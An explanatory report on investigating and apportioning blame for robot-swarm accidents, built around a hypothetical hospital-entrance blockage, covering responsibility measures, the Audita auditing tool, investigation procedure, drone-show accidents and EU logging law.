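| Architect | The door is wide enough for five robots and a patient | 1 | Almost certainly not |

Shapley shares depend on which of these rows investigators include. With only the robots and the console, the console's share is 1/3 and each robot's is 2/15. Adding the maker cuts the console's share to about a quarter, although the console did nothing different and its degree stays at 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* notes that degrees are meant to be comparable between models, while shares compare the parties within one model. A company could therefore lower its share of the bill by persuading investigators to add more parties.

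### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe software that calculates degrees of responsibility from a protected record. They designed it for multi-robot teams under a central "AI brain", not for swarms, but of the systems found, it comes closest to covering the whole process from log to verdict.

Every message in Audita includes its author, content, intended effect, signature, and references to the earlier messages that prompted it. The system rejects any command that cites no earlier message, and recipients acknowledge the messages they receive. A recorder seals the messages in batches with hashes, which the maker, the operator and the insurer can each keep. The software treats messages that fail a check as suspect and leaves them out of the analysis.

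Investigators then define the harm as a condition that became true at some moment, such as a violation of Rule B. Audita traces the citations back from that moment and collects the messages that led to it, along with any required message that nobody sent.

1. **Gate.** Audita drops commands whose effects never reached the harm. If someone had sent a sixth courier to the hospital and it had broken down on the way, that command would drop out here.
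2. **Grade.** It applies Halpern's 2015 definition. The degree is 1 divided by the number of events in the smallest joint cause, plus any events that have to be held at their actual values. R1 and R2 form a joint cause of two, so each gets 1/2. A party with several messages gets the highest degree that any of them earns.
3. **Replay.** It runs the incident again without the supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin. With fixed software versions and random numbers, the replay is exact. Otherwise Audita repeats it many times and gives a confidence interval.

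The verdict has four parts taken from negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. Under Audita, a party is culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the harm. At the hospital, the five robots would have helped cause the harm without breaching a duty, and the console would be culpable. If the broken-down sixth courier had been speeding, it would have breached a duty without helping to cause the harm. A party that merely passed on someone else's instruction is labelled separately, as a "conduit".

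### What Du and Chen prove

Their five main theorems assume that investigators can re-run the software, that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Under these assumptions, the theorems hold however badly a key's owner behaves.

The first theorem protects parties that kept to their duties. Suppose R5 had never come, and an intruder made R4 park at the door only after R4 received a routine position report from R6, a courier in another street. R6's report would then be decisive, with degree 1. Audita would list R6 as involved but could not find it culpable, because culpability requires a breach in R6's own signed conduct.

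Under the second theorem, if the people behind such a trick made an innocent party look more involved by departing from an agreed standard of behaviour, Audita can identify those departures and grade each person's part in them. The departures need not have caused the harm. If R5's owner had called it away from the hospital, the degrees of the other four robots would have risen from 1/2 to 1. Under the fifth theorem, people cannot turn this analysis against someone harmless. Withdrawing R5 from a crowded door breaks no duty, so its owner would not be culpable for framing anyone.

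The third theorem deals with destroyed evidence. If R5's messages disappear after the recorder has sealed them, R1's degree could be 1/2 (if R5 was at the door) or 1 (if it was not). Audita reports the whole range and whose messages are missing. Someone who deletes the evidence against them can make the verdict less certain, but the upper end of their range never falls below the degree that the full record proved.

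The fourth theorem limits every auditor who has only the record. No test of breach can both clear everyone who kept to their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm, because an agent can follow all its duties and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen choose to clear such an agent, which fits the law of negligence but leaves some harm with no culpable party.

### Results on language models and simulated accidents

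The first experiments used language models that solved school maths problems together. A planner set out the task, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen built three sets of 480 cases and deliberately introduced faults. In 138 of the 145 incidents with a bad outcome, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. They report this as 95–98% across the three sets, but their counts for one set, 43 of 47, come to 91%. A method that identifies only one responsible component would miss a cause in nearly all of these incidents.

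The second set of experiments used CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a factory with several robots. Du and Chen based its patterns on 42 public accident records. The table gives the total difference between the reported and the correct degrees, so zero is a perfect score.

| Method | Error on maths problems | Average error on five CulpaBench patterns |
|---|---|---|
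| Language model asked to name the culprit from the full log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one event at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

On the maths problems, Audita without duties did no better than removing one event at a time, so the gain came from checking duties. A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers scored 0.159, which is encouraging because real investigators don't have them either. Audita's lead over the Shapley value is small, and with the weakest of three language models the Shapley value was more accurate, at 0.041 against 0.111.

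Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench shows that it applies its theory of causes and duties correctly, but can't show that the theory divides responsibility as a court or a patient would. Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees of responsibility with a separate program that shares no code with Audita but applies the same theory. In addition, a method that may name only one culprit could not have scored well on shared causes.

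Two other tests depend less on the theory. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none". The main model was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, and newer models may answer "none" more often. In 74 further incidents, a robot started up and struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent a required order to halt. Audita blamed the missing order every time. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the party that should have sent the order as a suspect. An investigator with only a list of what the robots did could easily make the same mistake and overlook the console that sent nothing.

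Du and Chen also attacked the record. Forged entries did not change Audita's verdict, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures and seals, the same forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials. In 450 deletion tests, the reported range always included the correct degree. Insiders with valid keys made an innocent party look fully involved in all 600 incidents, but Audita identified the attacker each time and never found the innocent party culpable. In another 330 trials, every attempt to shift the blame for the framing to a harmless bystander failed. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so an attacker with other ideas might do better.

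### Would it work for a swarm?

A signed message takes 393 bytes and a complete incident 118 kilobytes, so storage would not be the main obstacle. Calculation is harder, because the time it takes roughly doubles with each possible cause. Eight causes took 0.92 seconds and 14 took 62 seconds. If the doubling continued, 20 would take over an hour and 30 about 47 days. The five couriers and the console are few enough to calculate directly, and for large groups of identical robots investigators can use a shortcut such as 1/(*n* − 3). However, a hundred robots that had each acted for different reasons would take too long to calculate.

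Replay is a bigger obstacle, since nobody can re-run the scene at the hospital door. Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on 184 existing logs that they could not replay. It named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while three ways of asking a language model scored 41.3%, 41.8% and 51.1%. Du and Chen call the results comparable, though the best method scored about ten points higher than Audita. Audita's advantage seems to disappear when investigators have only a log.

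The assumption that fits swarms least well is that all influence passes through messages. Du and Chen tested it by moving 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel. Audita then missed some responsibility (0.157 on their scale) but never assigned too much in 1,200 simulations. In a swarm, though, an auditor could assign too much. If R5 stopped because it saw R4 standing there, without any message passing between them, an auditor with only the messages would treat the five stops as independent and give R5 a degree of 1/2 instead of 0. R5 could prevent this by citing R4 in its log as the reason it stopped, but it would have to recognise which robot it had seen.

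CulpaBench's accident records also contain no case like the hospital one, which had more causes than were needed to produce the harm. In every recorded accident where several things went wrong, each of them was necessary for the accident to happen. Du and Chen took the pattern of surplus causes from law and philosophy. Their records come from workplaces where few robots act as a group, so they are weak evidence of how often a swarm would produce such cases.

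Finally, Audita can only analyse harm that occurs at a particular moment. It could analyse the blocked entrance but not a year in which the couriers served poorer streets less and less. The work is a preprint, and Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots.

### Cause, blame and liability

Kacianka and colleagues ask three separate questions about the vase that a cleaning robot may have broken: what caused the damage, who is responsible, and who is liable. If the maker sold the robot only for rooms without fragile objects, the owner may be responsible for using it near a vase. If the maker sold it for rooms with vases, the maker may be responsible for the same collision because it gave the robot no way to detect them. Investigators would similarly need to know whether the couriers' maker had offered them for use at busy hospital entrances.

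Blame also depends on what a party knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the party thought possible, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

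Suppose that before R5 reached the door, it gave these probabilities to the number of robots already waiting:

| Robots already waiting | Probability | R5's degree if it joins them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 1 |
| 4 | 10% | 1/2 |

If the robots all stay long enough to break Rule B, R5's degree of blame is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.25. If R5 should have asked its neighbours and learned that four were waiting, investigators can calculate its blame as if it had known this, which gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern compare this to a doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects but should have. Oddly, joining three robots counts as worse in the table than joining four, because the fourth robot blocks the door and the fifth only adds to the crowd. Most people would probably think less of a courier that drove up to a door it knew was blocked.

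Chockler and Halpern accept that neither number measures moral responsibility, because both leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. Beckers's formal definition of moral responsibility for AI systems, proposed in 2023, includes a causal condition and also requires the agent to have been aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. A courier robot with one line of code for stopping has no such awareness, so any moral blame has to fall on people.

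Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degrees roughly match how people allocate responsibility. But Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out that judgements about causes do not automatically carry over to blame or legal responsibility. For example, a marksman who caused a death may still have acted reasonably if the victim would otherwise have endangered other people's lives.

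In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares his approach with the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright applied to cases with too many causes. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. R1, R2, R3 and R5 were enough to block the entrance, but would not have been enough without R5, so R5 was a cause. The same reasoning applies to each of the other four robots. The test shows which robots were causes, but not how to divide the damages among them.

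Du and Chen offer their verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, and state that it does not apportion legal liability. The verdict depends heavily on the list of duties. When they kept the facts of an incident the same and changed only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If the courier company writes that list alone, it can leave out its own duties and be cleared by a correct calculation.

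### Responsibility gaps

Sometimes nobody seems to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term they originally used for machines that learn, because makers and users may not be able to predict what such machines will do. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps, which Longo applies to drone swarms with human operators. The hospital could have all four if nobody had given the console operator a duty to act.

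| Gap | What is missing | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | No robot, and no person, broke a duty |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | The operator cannot tell the patient why five robots gathered |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The council that allowed the couriers cannot explain the incident to residents |
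| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Nobody had the job of watching the door |

A good swarm record would help most with the second and third gaps, because both are failures to explain. It might also show that there was no culpability gap, for example if the maker had seen the same blockage in trials and ignored it. The record would not help with the fourth gap, because that gap existed before the first robot arrived.

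Some philosophers doubt that the concept of a responsibility gap is sound. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. The hospital example gives this view some support, since five human couriers with trolleys could block the same door without any of them doing wrong. However, the couriers could see the crowd and explain themselves afterwards.

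### The operator and everyone else

Giving the console operator a duty to order dispersal formally closes the culpability gap, but it may make the operator a moral crumple zone, blamed for everyone else's failures. The duty began at 14 s, and an order after 16 s would have come too late to clear the entrance within the 10-second limit. The operator would have had two seconds to give the order, with hundreds of couriers on the screen.

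Longo cites research finding that effective oversight requires a human supervisor to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Investigators can check the first two against the console's log. If the display never showed the blockage, or showed it at 18 s, the operator had no real chance to prevent the violation. The operator's silence would still have degree 1, but whoever designed the display or set the duty would be at fault for the breach.

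If the warning did appear in time, investigators should still find out why the operator didn't act. Longo separates failures of competence or overload from culpable violations and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. An operator with 40 other alerts on the screen was overloaded, while one who had switched off the alerts to watch a film committed a violation. A third might have seen the crowd but disagreed with the rule, perhaps correctly, thinking it safer to leave the robots still while people walked between them.

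To avoid leaving everything to the operator, Longo proposes tables that link a swarm's actions to the people who influenced them, with each person's responsibility in proportion to their actual ability and authority. Longo's example has four roles: interface engineer, operator, mission commander and organisation. It is an illustration from a review of the literature, not a scheme that anyone has tested on a swarm. It also has no row for the people who write the robots' local rules, who matter most at the hospital. A version for the couriers might look like this:

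| Role | Responsible for | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the control software | What a courier does when others are already waiting | Software version, trial results, risk assessment |
| Interface engineer | Showing a blockage clearly and in time | Console log, display tests |
| Operator | Responding to a warning | Alerts shown, orders sent, number of other tasks |
| Operations manager at the courier company | Which entrances the couriers use, and how many may go there | Delivery schedules, written limits |
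| Company management | Staffing, training and clear duties | Rotas, training records, earlier complaints |

Each row needs a named person or department with the power to act. If the operator can see the entrance but only the operations manager can order the robots to disperse, the duty to clear the entrance within 10 seconds should belong to the manager, who would then need to see the alerts too.

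## Investigating an incident: procedure, access and legal duties

No national agency investigates robot accidents the way one investigates air crashes. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues drew up a framework for investigating accidents with social robots, meaning robots that work among people, but could suggest only partial substitutes for such an agency. A care home in England could report an accident to the regulator for health and social care or the one for workplace safety, but the team doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. In many other settings, the victim could only contact the manufacturer and hope for its goodwill.

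### Who investigates

The 2020 framework proposes a team of five: an experienced lead investigator, an expert on how people and robots interact, an expert on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The first three must be independent. The other two have knowledge that no outsider has, but either might want to hide a mistake. It would be safer for these two to explain the data and answer questions without deciding the findings.

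For swarms, Winfield and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a governance board should appoint an independent team to investigate. The board would start the investigation after a serious accident unless a regulator did so first. It could also order changes to how the swarm operates. Its members would be representatives of the groups the swarm affects, the head of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who would chair it.

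The board would also oversee the swarm's daily work. During a probationary period, it would monitor the swarm closely on a dashboard and could open the logs behind each summary. Once unexpected behaviour became rare enough, the board would switch to lighter oversight. A serious accident would put the swarm back on probation.

The board has a conflict of interest when it appoints the team that investigates its own decisions. For example, if it had ended the couriers' probation a week before the hospital incident, despite reports of crowding at other doors, it would be choosing the people who judge that decision. An outside body should appoint the team in such cases. The board is still only a proposal for systems that barely exist, so nobody knows how well it would work.

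Most investigations in aviation and healthcare are much smaller than the ones that reach the news. According to the 2020 framework, airlines and hospitals each carry out hundreds or thousands a year, many into near misses, and often finish them within days or weeks. If the blocked entrance did the patient no lasting harm, an investigation of this size would be enough.

### Securing the logs and deciding whether to stop

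As soon as anyone reports a problem, the company should first stop the robots from overwriting their logs, which may happen within a few hours if the camera is on. It should then copy the logs and give a hash of each copy to someone outside the company. It also needs the console's log, the software version each robot was running and the footage from any camera over the door, which the hospital may delete on its own schedule.

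The operating team must then decide whether the swarm can keep operating. Under the 2025 framework, an accident that causes harm may require the team to withdraw every robot and shut down operations. After a near miss or odd behaviour, the team must judge whether it can safely investigate while the swarm keeps working. If only a small cluster is behaving strangely, the team can remove those robots and leave the rest running. Winfield and colleagues say operators will need protocols for this decision, but do not provide any.

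At the hospital, withdrawing R1 to R5 would achieve little, because the other couriers follow the same local rules and could block the same door the next day. A better temporary measure would be to keep all couriers away from that entrance while the rest of the service continues. If the delay had seriously harmed the patient, the company should probably withdraw the whole swarm until it knew whether other entrances were at risk. The withdrawal order should tell the robots where to go, since couriers that stop where they are could block more doors.

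### What happened, why, and how to prevent it

Both frameworks use three questions from established accident investigation: what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent it from happening again. Under the 2020 framework, investigators answer the second question with why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and others developed. They collect the evidence, extract the facts, and list which events led to which, including "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. They then draw a graph with the accident at the top and its causes below, and apply the counterfactual test to each link.

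Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident. An elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair, falls in her kitchen, and lies there because her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The robot's log shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub over the previous 24 hours, including when Rose fell, and that its navigation sensors were producing faulty data. A cleaner mentions, while describing her usual routine, that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant. The investigators need both the log and the cleaner's account to conclude that cleaning had almost certainly damaged the sensors, because the log doesn't record the disinfectant and the cleaner had noticed nothing wrong with the robot.

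The investigators' graph has two accidents at the top, the fall and the missing alarm. The robot did not cause the fall, but it failed to raise the alarm because it was too far away to hear Rose, its sensors were damaged and its connection to the hub was down. Rose had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet needed the hub too, so wearing it would not have helped. The investigators therefore ranked a backup connection for the robot first among their recommendations, well above reminding Rose to wear her bracelet.

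In the hospital case, investigators should test groups of robots as well as single ones, because removing just one courier would not have prevented the violation. The graph should also include two unevents: nobody programmed a fourth courier to wait elsewhere, and the console sent no order to disperse. The unevents are more useful for prevention than R5 stopping for people, because someone can write a new local rule or add a console alert, but nobody can sensibly recommend that R5 no longer stop.

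Accident investigators normally keep their work separate from any inquiry into blame. In aviation, the information they collect in a major investigation may only be used to improve safety, so that staff can speak openly. The console operator is more likely to admit missing an alert if the admission will not go to the company's insurer. The patient may still have a claim, so a separate liability inquiry could use its own sealed copy of the logs and conduct its own interviews.

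### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS tried out this procedure by staging robot accidents with volunteers. In the exoskeleton exercise, which Winfield and colleagues describe in the most detail, only the person who had the accident knew the full story beforehand. The other actors knew their own roles and first saw the accident, or its aftermath, during the performance. The investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only the type of robot involved.

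| Date | Accident | People | What the recorder added to testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (pilot) and July 2022 | Someone lies injured at home while a Pepper care robot wanders about | Five actors and two investigators each time | Helped investigators work out the robot's role, but the details are unpublished |
| June 2023 | A girl becomes distressed by a robot dog after a virus changes its behaviour | Witnesses and investigators; nobody acted out the harm | Helped them find the cause of the dog's behaviour |
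| February 2024 | A warehouse worker in a powered suit scuffles with a colleague, then collapses while lifting boxes alone | Six roles and two investigators | Strong evidence of a power failure, weak evidence about the scuffle |

The care-robot accident was essentially the same as Rose's. Winfield writes that the investigators in the pilot combined the recorder's data with testimony that was "not always reliable", but he withheld their findings so that the team could reuse the scenario. RoboTIPS later promised a full report on the July exercise, but none has turned up, so readers cannot tell which facts came from the recorder and which from the witnesses.

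The 2024 exercise is more informative because the witnesses disagreed. The worker said that the suit had suddenly stopped responding. His manager thought that he was upset after the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. The zeros in the log supported the worker, and so did the paramedic's report that the suit was too stiff for him to move the injured arm. But the investigators could learn only from people, not from the log, that the worker had ignored advice to take a break and had not waited for a new supervisor.

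They recommended fitting the suit with a fail-safe to stop it freezing under load and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They also recommended keeping co-workers at a distance and making it compulsory to obey a manager's instruction to stop work.

The investigators interviewed everyone before they read the log. They later thought that reading it first would have led to more precise questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. For the hospital, investigators could ask the operator to describe the incident in their own words, then read the swarm record, and then ask specific questions. This order would keep the record from influencing the operator's first account.

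The exercises are limited evidence for the procedure because Carl Macrae, who led the 2024 investigation, had co-written the 2020 framework, and each exercise involved only one robot. The next step would be to stage a blocked entrance with five robots and give one team of investigators the merged logs, and another team only the witnesses and camera footage. Comparing the teams' conclusions would show what the logs added.

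### Drone shows in Melbourne and Orlando

In January 2025, Winfield and colleagues knew of no work on accident investigation specifically for swarms. Since then, official investigators have published their findings on an accident involving 500 drones, although they were a swarm only in the loose sense.

On 14 July 2023, 427 drones from a swarm launched for a light show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour ended up in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, attributes the losses to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots, and the wind over the harbour was more than twice that. Much of the report's timeline comes from a screen and audio recording that the pilot had started on the ground station 50 minutes before the show.

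| Time | What the recording shows |
|---|---|
| 17:50 to 18:17 | Three wind readings of 12 to 14 knots, taken at ground level |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, with a 10-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones have errors |
| 18:31:11 | The drones start moving to the show area, after 78 more have reported being out of position |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any |
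| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches all the drones still connected |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot therefore had about half a minute between the first errors and the move towards the show area. The ground station's screen showed the wind speed affecting the drones during the flight, but the pilot did not know it was there, and the software gave no warning when the wind passed the limit. Investigators who had only a recording of the screen could easily have concluded that the pilot had ignored the wind. If the hospital's console had displayed the blockage, investigators would similarly have to ask whether the operator knew where to look.

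Investigators also had to rule out the possibility that an attacker had fed the drones false satellite positions. They compared the positions shown in a recording of the ground station's screen with footage from the city's cameras. The two matched, so the drones had been where they reported being. Divers never found 191 of the drones, and any data on board was lost. The screen recording and camera footage survived because they were stored elsewhere.

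The operator gave the first account, advising that all but one of the drones had landed within the show area, according to papers released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure. The ATSB later found that multiple drones had crossed the boundary of their permitted area. Both statements could be true, since a drone can cross a boundary and come back, but the first alone would have made the accident seem much better contained. The operator was also conducting its own investigation for the aviation regulator.

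In response to the findings, the operator now uses two approved pilots for every show, sends up single drones to measure the wind and has fixed points in the launch sequence at which the crew can stop. Investigators also recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alert. The ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) announced these changes and the recommendation two years and a day after the accident, so evidence may have to be kept far longer than a robot's memory can hold it.

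In Orlando, on 21 December 2024, drones from another show of about 500 collided and fell, and one seriously injured a child. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The operator said its logs showed that the whole show had been rotated by 7 degrees, which would put a drone 50 metres from the centre of rotation about six metres out of position. The misalignment put the boundary too close to the audience, and the operator had also set a boundary margin of 5 metres instead of its standard 1 metre.

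Each drone stored its own data on a memory card. The operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their cards to the NTSB's laboratory. The police recovered one more drone, and five are thought to be in the lake. This is the closest real case to collecting separate logs from many robots. The preliminary report does not include the laboratory's results, and no final report has been found, so the 7-degree figure still depends on the operator's reading of its own logs.

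In Melbourne, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position, and most of them later came down in the harbour. Ordering them all home would probably have caused more collisions, because they had no sensors for avoiding one another. In Orlando, the pilot instead let the remaining drones finish, judging this safer for the audience than pausing them, and they landed without further trouble. Operators of any large group of robots should therefore work out in advance how to stop it safely.

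Neither group was a robot swarm in the strict sense, because the drones had assigned flight paths. Each Melbourne drone followed a preprogrammed list of timed positions. Investigators can compare a drone's actual position with its planned one, and the Melbourne software did this itself, reporting an error when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target. The hospital couriers have no assigned positions, so investigators would need a rule about the group, such as Rule B, to detect the crowd at the door.

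A third accident stopped the drone show at the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* thought the drones were well outside their flying zones and fell within metres of people. Investigators could use position logs to check whether the drones left their zones, but would need witnesses or cameras to establish how close they fell to people.

### Recording duties in EU law

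Winfield and colleagues assume in their 2025 framework that the EU's AI Act covers robot swarms and will class some of them as high-risk. The Act may not cover the simplest swarms, because it defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. It would cover a courier robot that recognises people with a neural network, but may not cover one that stops because of a single hand-written line of code.

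Most of the recording duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. In the version adopted in 2024, a robot is high-risk if its AI is a safety component that an independent body must assess under EU product law, or if its use is on a list that includes managing road traffic and some police work.

| Articles of the AI Act | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
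| 19 and 26 | Providers and professional users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise |
| 21 | The provider must give authorities access to its logs if they make a reasoned request |
| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died and 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

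Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. If the couriers' maker released a software update the day after a serious accident, it could break this rule even if the update made the robots safer.

The Act requires a log that helps to identify risks and monitor the system, but no article requires a robot to log its reason for stopping or the number of robots nearby. A "serious incident" means, among other things, a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. An 18-second delay that harmed nobody would not have to be reported.

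These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Those products would include most robots. The amendments may also affect which robots fall under the AI Act and which under the Machinery Regulation, so a maker should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 version.

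The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring an ethical black box. Autonomous machines whose control systems have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must be able to record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and those data must be kept for one year. For machinery more generally, a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must be available for five years after each upload. Investigators could use that log to find out which version R5 was running.

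Both kinds of data are meant only to show a national authority that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The patient could not use these rules to demand R5's log. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that was trained before sale and has not changed since.

| Group of robots | AI Act logs | Machinery Regulation records of safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
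| Couriers with only hand-written rules | Probably not required | Probably not required, though the version log is |
| Couriers that rely on machine learning to stop safely | Probably required, subject to the 2026 amendments | Required if the behaviour counts as self-evolving |
| Drone shows that follow a fixed plan | Probably not required | Probably not required, as aviation law governs flight safety |
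| Drones made only for military use | Not required | Not required |

Neither law mentions robot swarms or requires anyone to combine the logs of several robots. Even if each of the hospital's couriers kept a lawful log, investigators might be unable to tell how many were at the door. A hospital or council that wants a combined record should therefore ask for one in its contract.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

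In their 2025 framework, Winfield and colleagues ask operators to collect each robot's sensory inputs in case of an accident, but in their courier example they recommend deleting images as soon as possible. They do not explain how an operator should do both.

Under EU data protection law, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, but people can't have their data erased if someone needs the data for a legal claim. The company may therefore keep the hospital images for the patient's claim, but it can't keep every image from every street in case someone complains later.

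Part of the answer is to keep short written entries for at least six months and delete most images within minutes. Investigators can check Rules A and B from the entries alone, which record distances, wheel movements and waiting times. At ten 200-byte entries a second, R5 would write about 32 gigabytes in six months of continuous work, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Camera stills in the draft standard's format would add about 970 gigabytes.

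Deleting the images makes any errors in the written entries harder to detect. If dirt on R5's sensor produced "person within 1 m" when nobody was there, a picture would be the easiest way to find out. Incident-triggered saving reduces this problem. Each robot holds the last minute of images (six stills, one every ten seconds) and saves them only when it receives a signal.

A crash or an emergency stop could automatically signal the robots to save their images, but neither occurred at the hospital. R5 could not have sent the signal because it detected only two of the four robots at the door. The console could count waiting robots from their position reports and tell all five to save their images once the entrance had been blocked for 10 seconds. That signal would go out at 19 s, early enough to preserve images from before R1 arrived. The robots should also save their images when someone presses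 a complaint button on any of them, because designers will not anticipate every kind of harm.

Triggers work badly for harm that builds up slowly. If courier robots serve poorer streets less and less over a year, no single minute of recording would be worth saving. Investigators would need long-term delivery records, which are sensitive even without pictures, since regular deliveries from a pharmacy to one address suggest that someone there is ill. Removing names would not do much to hide who that person is on a street with ten houses.

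Controlling who can open these records matters more than deleting them. The governance board's dashboard would let its members, including some local residents or shopkeepers, open the underlying logs. Members should normally see only totals, such as the number of blocked entrances per week. Opening an individual log should require a named case, and the system should record who opened it and when.

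The courier company should not control that access alone, since it could then refuse to open a log that embarrassed it. The company, the hospital and the board's independent chair could each hold part of the decryption key, and any two parts would open the log. No single holder could browse people's delivery records, and the company couldn't block an investigation that the other two supported.

After a signal or a complaint, the saved images should stay locked until the investigation and any claim are over, which in Melbourne would have meant at least two years. The company can then delete them without breaking the hash chain if the recorder stored the images separately and put only their hashes in the chain. The patient should receive the findings and any images of themselves, with other people's faces blurred.
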